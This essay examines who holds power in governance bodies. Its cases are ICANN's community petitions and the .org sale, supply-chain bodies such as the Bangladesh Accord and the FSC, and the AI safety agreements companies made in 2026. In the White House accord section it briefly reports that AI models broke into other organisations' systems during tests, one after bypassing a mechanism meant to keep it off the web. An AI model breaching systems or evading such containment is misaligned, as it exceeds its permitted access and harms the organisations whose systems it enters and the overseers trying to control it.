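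Meijer's last argument isn't very reassuring, since ALAC was trying to use one of those measures. He may be right that an obvious abuse would unite more of the groups, but a review that is postponed a few months at a time may never look like one.

Some country registries weren't keen on the new bylaw either. In *ALAC Rejection Action Petition Notice* (Reynoso and Disspain, 2026), Chris Disspain reminded the others that these registries had thought it unnecessary but were happy to go along with people who wanted it. Under ICANN's rules, such mild doubts help the board, because a group that isn't sure can do nothing.

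The address registries asked their five regional communities for views on the petition and declined to support it because nobody wrote in favour, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The generic names group also declined. On 9 June the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process before a public forum or vote could take place.

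ALAC's tactics may have contributed to this. It sent the petition on the last possible day, which surprised some of the people whose help it needed. Zuck told colleagues in Seville that seven days was ridiculously little time for a group as divided as the generic names group, but he wasn't sure that earlier notice would have changed the result. Greg Shatan, another ALAC participant, suggested telling the other groups as soon as ALAC starts discussing a petition, which might bring in support or show ALAC how to change the text.

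Avri Doria said that a couple of board members were very happy to see ALAC use the procedure, even though its petition had failed. They may have meant it, but it was easy for them to welcome the petition after it had failed.

### When the groups agree

The same system works smoothly for changes that nobody opposes. The groups approved changes to fundamental bylaws in 2023 and July 2026. Both sets of changes concerned how ICANN oversees the service that maintains the master list. According to BTW Media, four groups supported the 2026 changes and the governments abstained. A public forum about them in June was scheduled for 75 minutes and finished in 30.

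Ordinary bylaw changes can take effect without any vote. In 2023 the board changed the rules for the nominating committee, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023) records that nobody petitioned against the change.

These approvals limit the board, since it couldn't have changed the fundamental bylaws without them. But the board had proposed the changes itself, so we can't learn much from the approvals about whether users' representatives can stop something it wants. The board may also drop some plans because it expects a petition, and that influence would be very hard to see.

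### Who will choose what to review?

A draft of the redesign that the country registries wanted came out in June 2026. The Review of Reviews Cross Community Group's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026) would keep an accountability review every five years, but the groups would have to agree on its topics each time.

Seven groups would take part: the five with joint powers and two technical committees. Each group and the board could suggest up to three topics. A new committee would shorten the list, and a topic would go forward only if at least five of the seven groups endorsed it. ALAC, which has twice failed to find an ally, would therefore need four to get its own topic reviewed. ICANN's board and staff would also have representatives on the committee, so ICANN would help choose the topics for its own review.

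The draft has advantages for users too. If the committee recommended delaying a review, it would have to give reasons and a time limit. Community members would also monitor whether ICANN carries out the recommendations. ALAC has wanted this for years, and in its 2026 petition it complains that ICANN still hasn't properly carried out recommendations from a 2018 review of competition and consumer trust.

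### The price of a .org name

Many charities and community groups use .org addresses. Public Interest Registry, a non-profit set up by the Internet Society, runs .org under a contract with ICANN. Until 2019 the contract capped increases in the yearly price, then $9.93 a name, at 10% a year. The cap was loose, since it would have let the price reach almost $26 after ten years.

In 2019 ICANN proposed removing the cap. It received more than 3,000 public comments, nearly all of them opposed, and removed the cap anyway. Probably fewer people had thought about the issue than the number of comments suggests, because campaigners supplied ready-made text and some of the opposition came from investors who own many domain names. Most internet users don't own a domain name and would never see the price.

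ICANN argued that its standard contract had no price cap, that customers could choose from more than 1,200 other endings, and that they could renew for up to ten years before a price rise took effect. This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a first address, but less convincing for a charity that has printed the same .org address on its leaflets for 20 years, because moving would cost much more than a few dollars.

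The five groups had no power to reject the decision, because it changed a contract rather than a budget or bylaw. Namecheap, a registrar, took ICANN to an independent review panel. Almost three years later, in December 2022, the panel found that ICANN had broken its own transparency rules. The board had discussed the matter in private and left the decision to staff. The panel recommended that ICANN consider studying whether a cap would serve the public, but did not restore the old one.

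### Who stopped the .org sale?

In November 2019, less than five months after the cap ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry had about 10 million names, so each $1 increase in the yearly price of a name could bring the new owner about $10 million a year.

On 30 April 2020 ICANN's board refused consent to a change of control of the .org registry, as its contract with the registry allowed. It objected that a non-profit would become a company answerable to investors and carry $360 million of debt, and it doubted that the buyer's promises to .org's users were enforceable enough.

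ALAC had little formal power over this. The five groups have the right to approve sales of ICANN's own assets, but not of a registry's. ALAC could advise the board, which it did in January 2020, and the users' one director had one of the board's 16 votes.

Outside pressure was much stronger. Charities and digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ran a large public campaign, and members of the US Congress questioned the deal. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised the state's non-profits, including ICANN. He asked ICANN for documents in January, and on 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. The board refused consent 15 days later.

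The timing suggests that Becerra's letter mattered a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the board would otherwise have approved the sale. The board had been asking about the debt and the buyer's plans for months. Most likely, outside pressure, especially the risk of a fight with the attorney general, made the board willing to use a veto it already had. The dispute over the price cap also drew thousands of objections, but no official with legal power over ICANN took them up.

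### Do domain businesses dominate?

Critics have long said that ICANN serves the companies it has contracts with. Registries and registrars provide nearly all of its income through the fees they pay on domain names. The council of the generic names group has two halves, and most decisions need a majority in both. Registries and registrars also control one of these halves, with only about a third of the council's votes, so they can block a policy that everyone else wants.

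ALAC argued similarly in its 2026 petition that ICANN had neglected the reviews because it was concentrating on a new round of domain name endings, which would bring in a lot of money. This is plausible, but the petition gives no evidence that the money caused the delay.

The two failed petitions are weak evidence of control by domain businesses. Governments and address registries, which have little to gain from selling more domain names, also declined to help ALAC. The country registries do run domain names, but many of their members are volunteers at ICANN and were plausibly tired of reviews. Domain businesses don't always oppose users. Namecheap challenged the end of the price cap, and Zuck said that the registries' comments on the redesign supported much of what ALAC wanted on carrying out recommendations.

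The price cap is a stronger case for the critics, since ICANN gave a registry more freedom to raise prices even though almost all the comments opposed it. But the strict test for capture that Carpenter and Moss propose requires evidence that the industry's efforts brought about the decision. ICANN's staff may simply have preferred one standard contract and disliked setting prices.

There is also a good argument for making the joint powers hard to use. BTW Media points out that a single well-organised interest could take over one of the groups, but would find it much harder to take over several. If the threshold were low enough for ALAC to block a budget alone, domain businesses could block one too, and might do so to cut the money ICANN spends on enforcing their contracts.

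This argument is much stronger for the final vote than for the early steps. A public forum can't overturn anything, so there is little danger in letting a single group call for it. BTW Media suggests holding a hearing before the final vote or giving the groups more time to respond to complicated petitions. A hearing would have let ALAC make its case directly to the country registries' members in 2025, when only one of them had commented.

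## Do supply-chain bodies with mixed boards protect the people they are about?

Like ICANN, many of the bodies that set standards for factories, farms, forests and mines have boards on which companies and civil society share decisions. Most date from the 1990s and 2000s, after campaigners exposed sweatshops and forest destruction in the supply chains of famous brands. Governments had done little about companies that sold in one country and produced in another, so some campaign groups agreed to write voluntary rules with the companies they had been attacking.

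In a typical body, the board adopts a standard, for example that farms may not employ children. A farm that wants the body's label hires an approved auditor, who visits, checks the records and interviews some workers. If the auditor finds a breach, the farm must fix it by a deadline or risk losing the label. Between audits, workers or neighbours may be able to complain to the body.

Factory audits can miss serious dangers. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. A bank and several shops there closed the next day, but garment workers went in under pressure from their managers, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had visited two of the building's factories shortly before the collapse.

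### A study of 40 bodies

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest study of these bodies and covers 40 of them. MSI Integrity (MSI stands for "multi-stakeholder initiative") is a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic. Over ten years its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, and observed meetings at some of the bodies. The 40 bodies deal with products such as palm oil, cotton, toys and fish, and have more than 10,000 member companies.

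Almost all the boards include both companies and civil society groups, but only five (13%) include people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine. Those people don't have a majority on any board. Campaign groups are supposed to speak for them, but often have little money, disagree among themselves and need companies' votes to change anything. A company that dislikes a reform can also delay it until the campaigners run out of time or money.

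The complaint systems are weak too. Thirteen of the bodies don't have one. Of the 27 that do, only seven publish the outcomes of specific complaints, and only four publish how many complaints they receive or resolve. Only six bodies offer complainants any help, such as an advocate, and only three require anyone to ask injured people what remedy they want. Only ten provide online information about complaints in a language other than English, though many of the workers they cover don't speak English.

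Many of the standards also leave out the conduct of brands. Brands that pay very low prices or demand very fast delivery make it harder for factories to treat their workers well, but only two of eight prominent supply-chain bodies explicitly recognised the need for responsible purchasing. Only one of the eight required a living wage by a fixed date. MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020) describes tea that carried Fairtrade and Rainforest Alliance labels although some workers earned as little as 14 cents a day.

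MSI Integrity concluded that the whole experiment had failed. It thinks that these bodies can be useful places to learn and build trust, but that they don't protect people from abuse and that governments shouldn't treat them as a substitute for law. Its director, Amelia Evans, went further, saying corporations had "captured and dominated" them, according to *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, an article from the Harvard clinic.

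The evidence is much stronger on how these bodies are designed than on what they achieve. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they are meant to protect in the previous five years, and outside studies, mostly of farming and forestry, found mixed results. A body with a bad complaint system could still make farms safer. So the study shows that most of these bodies can't demonstrate that they protect people, which is a serious criticism after two or three decades, but it doesn't show that all of them fail.

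Bennett Freeman, who helped found or sat on the boards of several of these bodies, replied on the blog of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. He argued that their founders meant them to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, and that it is very hard to count abuses that didn't happen. He also defended their modest goals. The Global Network Initiative, for example, deals with how internet companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance, so it is unfair to blame it for not fixing every online privacy problem.

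Freeman is right that a body should be judged partly by what would exist without it. Even a weak voluntary standard may help if the alternative is no rules at all, but it may do harm if politicians drop a law because the standard exists. The study doesn't show which is more common. Freeman also conceded some of the study's criticisms, including that the Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing factories, had suffered because trade unions weren't on its board.

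### The Accord and the Alliance

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands set up two safety programmes in the same country and industry, and only one gave unions power over it.

Unions and campaigners were already seeking a binding agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks, Gap helped write the text in 2011 but refused to sign it, and announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its own suppliers. The building collapsed six months later. Within weeks, brands began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the Accord started with 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and had 220 brands by July 2015.

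Unions and brands each had up to three seats on the Accord's steering committee, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. Neither side alone had a majority of the seven members. Either side could appeal a dispute to arbitration, and courts in a brand's home country could enforce the result.

The committee hired a chief safety inspector but couldn't interfere with inspections or stop the inspector from publishing reports. The reports were due within six weeks. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs, stop buying from any that kept refusing, and agree on prices or other help that made the repairs affordable. The brands also had to make suppliers respect workers' right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought was unsafe, a right the workers at Rana Plaza had needed.

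Several American retailers wouldn't sign. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, attributes this to the unions' role and the binding arbitration. The retailers joined other companies, including Gap and Walmart, in forming the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The two programmes compare as follows:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Unions and brands with equal seats, under an ILO chair | 29 companies |
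| Could unions take a brand to binding arbitration? | Yes | No |
| What happened to a factory that refused repairs | Brands had to stop buying from it | All the members stopped buying from it |
| Size | More than 1,800 factories inspected | 600 to 700 factories |
| Reported repairs | 83% of the hazards from the first inspections, by January 2018 | 93% of faults, by December 2018 |

IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) gives the Accord's figures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) gives the Alliance's repair rate in its summary of the Alliance's final report. The Alliance looks slightly better on these numbers, but it had 11 more months and far fewer factories.

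It also dropped 178 factories for making too little progress, which may have raised its average. Suppose 80 factories have fixed 95% of their faults and 20 have fixed half, with the same number of faults in each. The overall rate is 86%. If the programme drops the 20 slow factories from the count, the rate rises to 95% without any further repairs. The Accord had the reverse problem, because brands kept adding new suppliers. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord with eliminating more than 97,000 hazards but also reports substantial delays.

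Both programmes got many dangerous buildings repaired. The Alliance did this without giving unions a vote, which is evidence against the idea that safety improves only when workers share control. But its members had strong reasons to act, since another collapse would have badly damaged their brands. Donaghey and Reinecke concluded that a company-led programme can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that building something that lasts requires workers' involvement.

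### Taking a brand to arbitration

The Accord's unions used arbitration twice, filing cases against two fashion brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in July and October 2016. In the second case, they argued that the brand hadn't made its suppliers fix hazards on time or ensured that the suppliers could afford the repairs. None of the brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs, and each still had at least one high-risk hazard, such as a missing fire door or sprinkler system.

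Both brands settled before the tribunal ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a union-run fund for supply-chain workers. The case seems to have sped up some repairs even before the settlement. IndustriALL reports that one supplier went from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90% in the year after the unions filed, although many others stayed near 50%.

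This is more than any outsider in the Kimberley Process could force a government to do. But the settlement took 15 months, and the unions relied on a law firm that worked for free. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), so shoppers couldn't punish them. The threat of arbitration may have made other brands act sooner, but nobody has measured this.

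### Who paid for the repairs?

Factory owners paid for most of the repairs, but they weren't on the Accord's steering committee and only had a place on an advisory board. That made them outsiders to the agreement, though many were rich and powerful in Bangladesh. Brands were also pressing them to lower their prices, so the owners may have passed some of the cost on to workers.

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in a mix of the country's other industries that had followed similar trends before the Rana Plaza collapse. Garment workers' conditions, a measure that includes safety and benefits, improved by 0.45 standard deviations, a fairly large change. Women's wages in the garment industry were about 20% higher than expected in 2013 but 20%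 to 25% lower than expected by 2016. In 2016, these women also worked 3.4 more hours a week than similar women in the other industries.

These results reflect everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage, new laws and brands' reluctance to buy from small subcontractors. We therefore can't use them to work out how much the Accord or the Alliance contributed, or which was better for wages. Bossavie and colleagues don't claim that workers were worse off overall, because they couldn't measure how much workers would give up for a safer factory. But the drop in women's wages is large enough that repair rates alone are a poor measure of success.

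### Do safety committees work when someone enforces them?

In 2013 Bangladesh passed a law requiring every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted the law because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government barely enforced it. The Alliance decided to enforce the law on its own suppliers, and the economist Laura Boudreau persuaded the Alliance to choose at random which factories would go first.

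The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in 2017 and 2018. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, had the committee write a plan, and checked on it closely for six months. A factory that kept failing to show evidence of its work risked losing all the Alliance's members as customers. The other 43 went through the programme later.

Nearly all the factories already had a committee on paper, but one in ten committees had never met, and only 15% had ever checked the factory for risks. Unlike the token seats in Arnstein's examples, which were held by actual residents, the seats on one factory's "joint" committee were all held by managers, who later told some workers to pose as members.

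About five months after the first visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had checked their factory for risks, compared with 15% of the others. Factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of legal compliance and 0.14 to 0.16 higher on an index of safety. The safety improvement was small and came mainly from an inspection of the factory floor. Workers were somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and use machines with guards.

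Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, though only 62 factories had usable records and the result could be due to chance. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers reported more minor ones. Boudreau found no clear effect on wages or employment and no sign that productivity fell.

The gains came mostly in factories where managers already met often with workers. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations there, but by only 0.08 in the worse-managed half, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs for a while. Boudreau suggests those workers may have learned from the new committee that their managers weren't willing to listen. Three to four months after the close monitoring ended, the improvement in compliance had lasted, but the safety gain had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

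As with Finland's worker representatives, the committees seem to have helped mainly by passing information between workers and managers. They met more often and kept more detailed minutes, but there was little sign that workers gained bargaining power. Better information may be enough to fix a missing machine guard, which is cheap to replace once a manager knows about it, but the committees didn't speed up expensive building repairs.

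The experiment also gives a rare check on company monitoring. When Boudreau's team visited, 13 of the 36 committees that had been through the programme by then hadn't done a risk check, but the Alliance had recorded all 13 as having done one. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document. The Alliance partly funded the study but couldn't review or block the results.

Boudreau tested the effect of enforcement, not of creating a committee or letting workers choose its members. The Alliance required every factory to have a properly elected workers' body before joining the experiment, and often had to ask brands to oversee a new election. Both groups therefore had elected bodies, so comparing them can't show whether elections matter.

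### Three chambers for forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies wood and paper from forests that meet its standards. Each member belongs to an economic, environmental or social chamber. The economic chamber includes timber companies and retailers, and the social one includes unions, Indigenous organisations and other groups concerned with people's rights. At first, businesses held a quarter of the votes, but since 1996 each chamber has held a third. Members from richer and poorer countries have equal weight within each chamber.

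A motion at the FSC's general assembly needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies can't weaken the rules by winning over the environmental chamber and outvoting the social one. The same requirement lets the companies block stronger rules that the social chamber wants. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought the FSC wasn't protecting forests consistently.

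The evidence on the effects of certification is mixed. In a 2015 study, Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak compared Indonesian villages in certified logging areas with similar villages in uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that certification had reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and respiratory infections by about a third. But in a 2018 study of Mexico, Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter found no detectable effect on deforestation.

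In 2014, Paolo Cerutti and colleagues compared conditions for people in nine certified and nine uncertified logging areas in Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The certified areas had better living conditions for workers and better ways of settling disputes with villagers. Companies choose whether to seek certification, so the difference may exist because better employers were more likely to apply. None of these studies isolates the effect of the three chambers, because no similar label has the same standards and a different board.

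Villagers near a logging area don't automatically have a representative in the FSC's social chamber. Someone has to join on their behalf or bring a complaint. In 2013 the FSC cut ties with the timber company Danzer after Greenpeace complained about a subsidiary's role in a violent raid by soldiers and police on a village in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The villagers benefited from the support of a well-funded member, which many communities lack.

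### Which features came with results?

The threat of lost business has the best evidence. The Accord, the Alliance and Boudreau's experiment all relied on it, and each improved safety. The threat was unusually strong in Bangladesh because a factory could lose dozens of customers at once. But a farm that loses a label may still sell its crop, and MSI Integrity found that companies sometimes quit a body when it asks them to fix an abuse.

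Equal votes alone have a weaker record. The Alliance repaired factories without them, and the FSC has had mixed results with them. The Accord's unions got money from a brand because they had an enforceable contract, which they could have used even with only one seat on the committee. But brands probably wouldn't have signed such a contract with a group that had no power, and equal votes helped the unions choose the inspector and oversee the budget.

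It is much harder to say whether affected people do better when they choose their own representatives, because so few get the chance. Even the Accord's unions represented most garment workers only indirectly. In Boudreau's experiment, about 5% of the factories in the comparison group had a union. Where a factory had no union, the Accord required that workers elect at least half of its safety committee, but these committees had no vote on the Accord's steering committee.

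Workers' lack of a vote may matter most when they have to give something up. Unions and brands could agree fairly easily that buildings shouldn't collapse, and workers surely agreed too. Workers might have disagreed about how much pay to risk for the next round of repairs, but the Accord gave them no way to vote on that.

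## Who has a seat in the AI agreements being made now?

The Bangladesh Accord gave unions as many seats as brands, but as far as is publicly known, outsiders have no vote in any of the agreements the leading AI companies made in 2026. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a national standards body in July, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning one themselves.

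| | Who decides | Who advises | Who pays | Who has no known seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (signed) | Each company for itself, on dates agreed with the White House | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | The companies | Congress, smaller developers, users, workers |
| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | A mostly independent board, under federal oversight | AI companies, at first, on how to test models | Mostly the industry | Users, workers, other countries |
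| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned, with most details from anonymous sources) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | A science adviser, not yet chosen | The companies | The government, users, workers, and probably Meta at first |

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, on 29 September. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

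1. The company monitors what its models can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and stops them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The clause about breaking into systems followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after bypassing a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Hugging Face isn't a party to the accord, though it had more reason than most to want a say in these controls.

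The auditor is the closest thing to an outsider here, but the company chooses the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's directors. In Mascellino's description, none of the four layers includes public access to the auditor's report. In Bangladesh, by contrast, unions helped choose the inspector, who was free to publish.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by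 then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the whole arrangement is voluntary. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These meetings may matter more to outsiders than the audits, which each concern one company's conduct, because a shared standard could affect everyone who uses AI or competes with the six. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher mentions a place for outsiders at the meetings or a duty to publish minutes.

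The government arguably represents the public, because Americans elected the president and the task force can press the companies in ways that no consumer group could. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about mid-February to work out how the government should handle AI.

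But the administration has its own interests in AI. Trump wants fast development, and the companies have money and influence in Washington. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a September poll that the newspaper cites, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. These answers differ widely from the administration's policy, though a poll is a poor guide to what people would choose if they knew the downsides.

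Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who might sit on it.

### Hassabis's proposal

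Hassabis proposed a body closer to a regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay the Council on Foreign Relations dates to 14 July. The body would use scores on a regularly updated set of tests to decide which models count as "frontier", meaning the most capable. Frontier labs would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. If the reviews worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

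The body would test, for example, whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to deceive people. It would consult the labs when writing the first tests. Later it would develop secret ones, since a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis modeled his proposed AI watchdog on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and wants federal oversight. In his essay, he proposes board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said the board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, alongside people from industry, government and open source. He doesn't explain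 who would choose them.

Open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, are outsiders too, because a compulsory test written by rivals could keep their models off the market. A seat would let them object to such a test. It wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, since people who fear AI-assisted attacks may want stricter tests than the developers do.

 

A seat would let open-source developers object to such a test. It wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, since people who fear AI-assisted attacks may want stricter tests than the developers do.

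The independent experts raise a different problem, because a computer scientist can see that a test is too easy but has no special knowledge of how much risk other people are willing to take. Hassabis writes that society as a whole, not technologists alone, must settle questions about values and the future economy. He treats the standards body as a technical matter, which is reasonable for testing whether a model can design a virus but harder to justify for a slowdown. If a slowdown made a disaster less likely but delayed a new medicine by six months, someone would have to weigh the two, and patients would have no seat.

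Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. While membership is voluntary, a lab that dislikes a result could leave and stop paying. That risk would be smaller if the law required labs to take part and pay.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its name is tentative and its enforcement powers remain unclear, according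 to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

According to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

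The companies had wanted federal oversight. By this account, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. If that is right, two powerful insiders helped remove the part of the plan that most protected outsiders.

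Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that nobody would oversee the Authority the way the SEC oversees FINRA. The Authority might also certify the auditors companies would hire under the accord. The labs would then set the standard for auditors, choose among those who met it and pay them. Auditors would have an obvious reason to avoid upsetting the labs, though they could still be honest.

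Little is known about the board. The planners discussed several people for chief executive, chair and science adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. They hadn't yet approached everyone they discussed. The candidates for science adviser included two AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both could probably spot a weak safety test, but 李 doesn't mention any seat for users, workers or the public.

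Some competitors may also be left out. The planners don't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, although their models could qualify later. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but companies that stand to lose from a rule are often the first to notice its flaws.

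### Limits on pace, and the Paris Call

Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea the same day. On 30 November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

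OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

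The two companies' public argument is useful, but someone must also judge whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. If the labs judge one another, they may be lenient, because each will want to pass the same limit later. They may also be too harsh on a rival about to overtake them.

These are also decisions about how much risk other people should bear. Austin quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. That may be a sensible trade, and societies accept similar ones for cars and medicines. But they usually accept them through laws that voters can change, whereas the proposed limits would be an agreement among companies.

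Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, so the testers have no right to insist on it.

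### May the companies agree to slow down?

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to produce less without weighing its benefits, but they are more open to joint safety standards. An agreement to slow AI development could look like a limit on output or a safety standard.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument much like the one the labs might make. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that they would have to take that argument to Congress.

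A later case is more favourable to standards bodies, though not to companies that try to control them. In 1980 a private association was deciding whether its electrical safety code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from antitrust law. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. A board with real outsiders might therefore make a joint testing standard easier to defend in court, but it probably wouldn't protect a simple agreement to delay releasing models.

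Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that Amodei's essay and the replies to it on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because public statements of support aren't obviously an agreement to do anything in particular.

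Still, suing is more practical for subscribers than it was for the washing powder buyers. If an agreement between the labs to slow down cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, they would lose $60 million in total and could claim triple that under American antitrust law. But that law protects competition, so it gives nobody a claim if the labs compete so hard that they go too fast.

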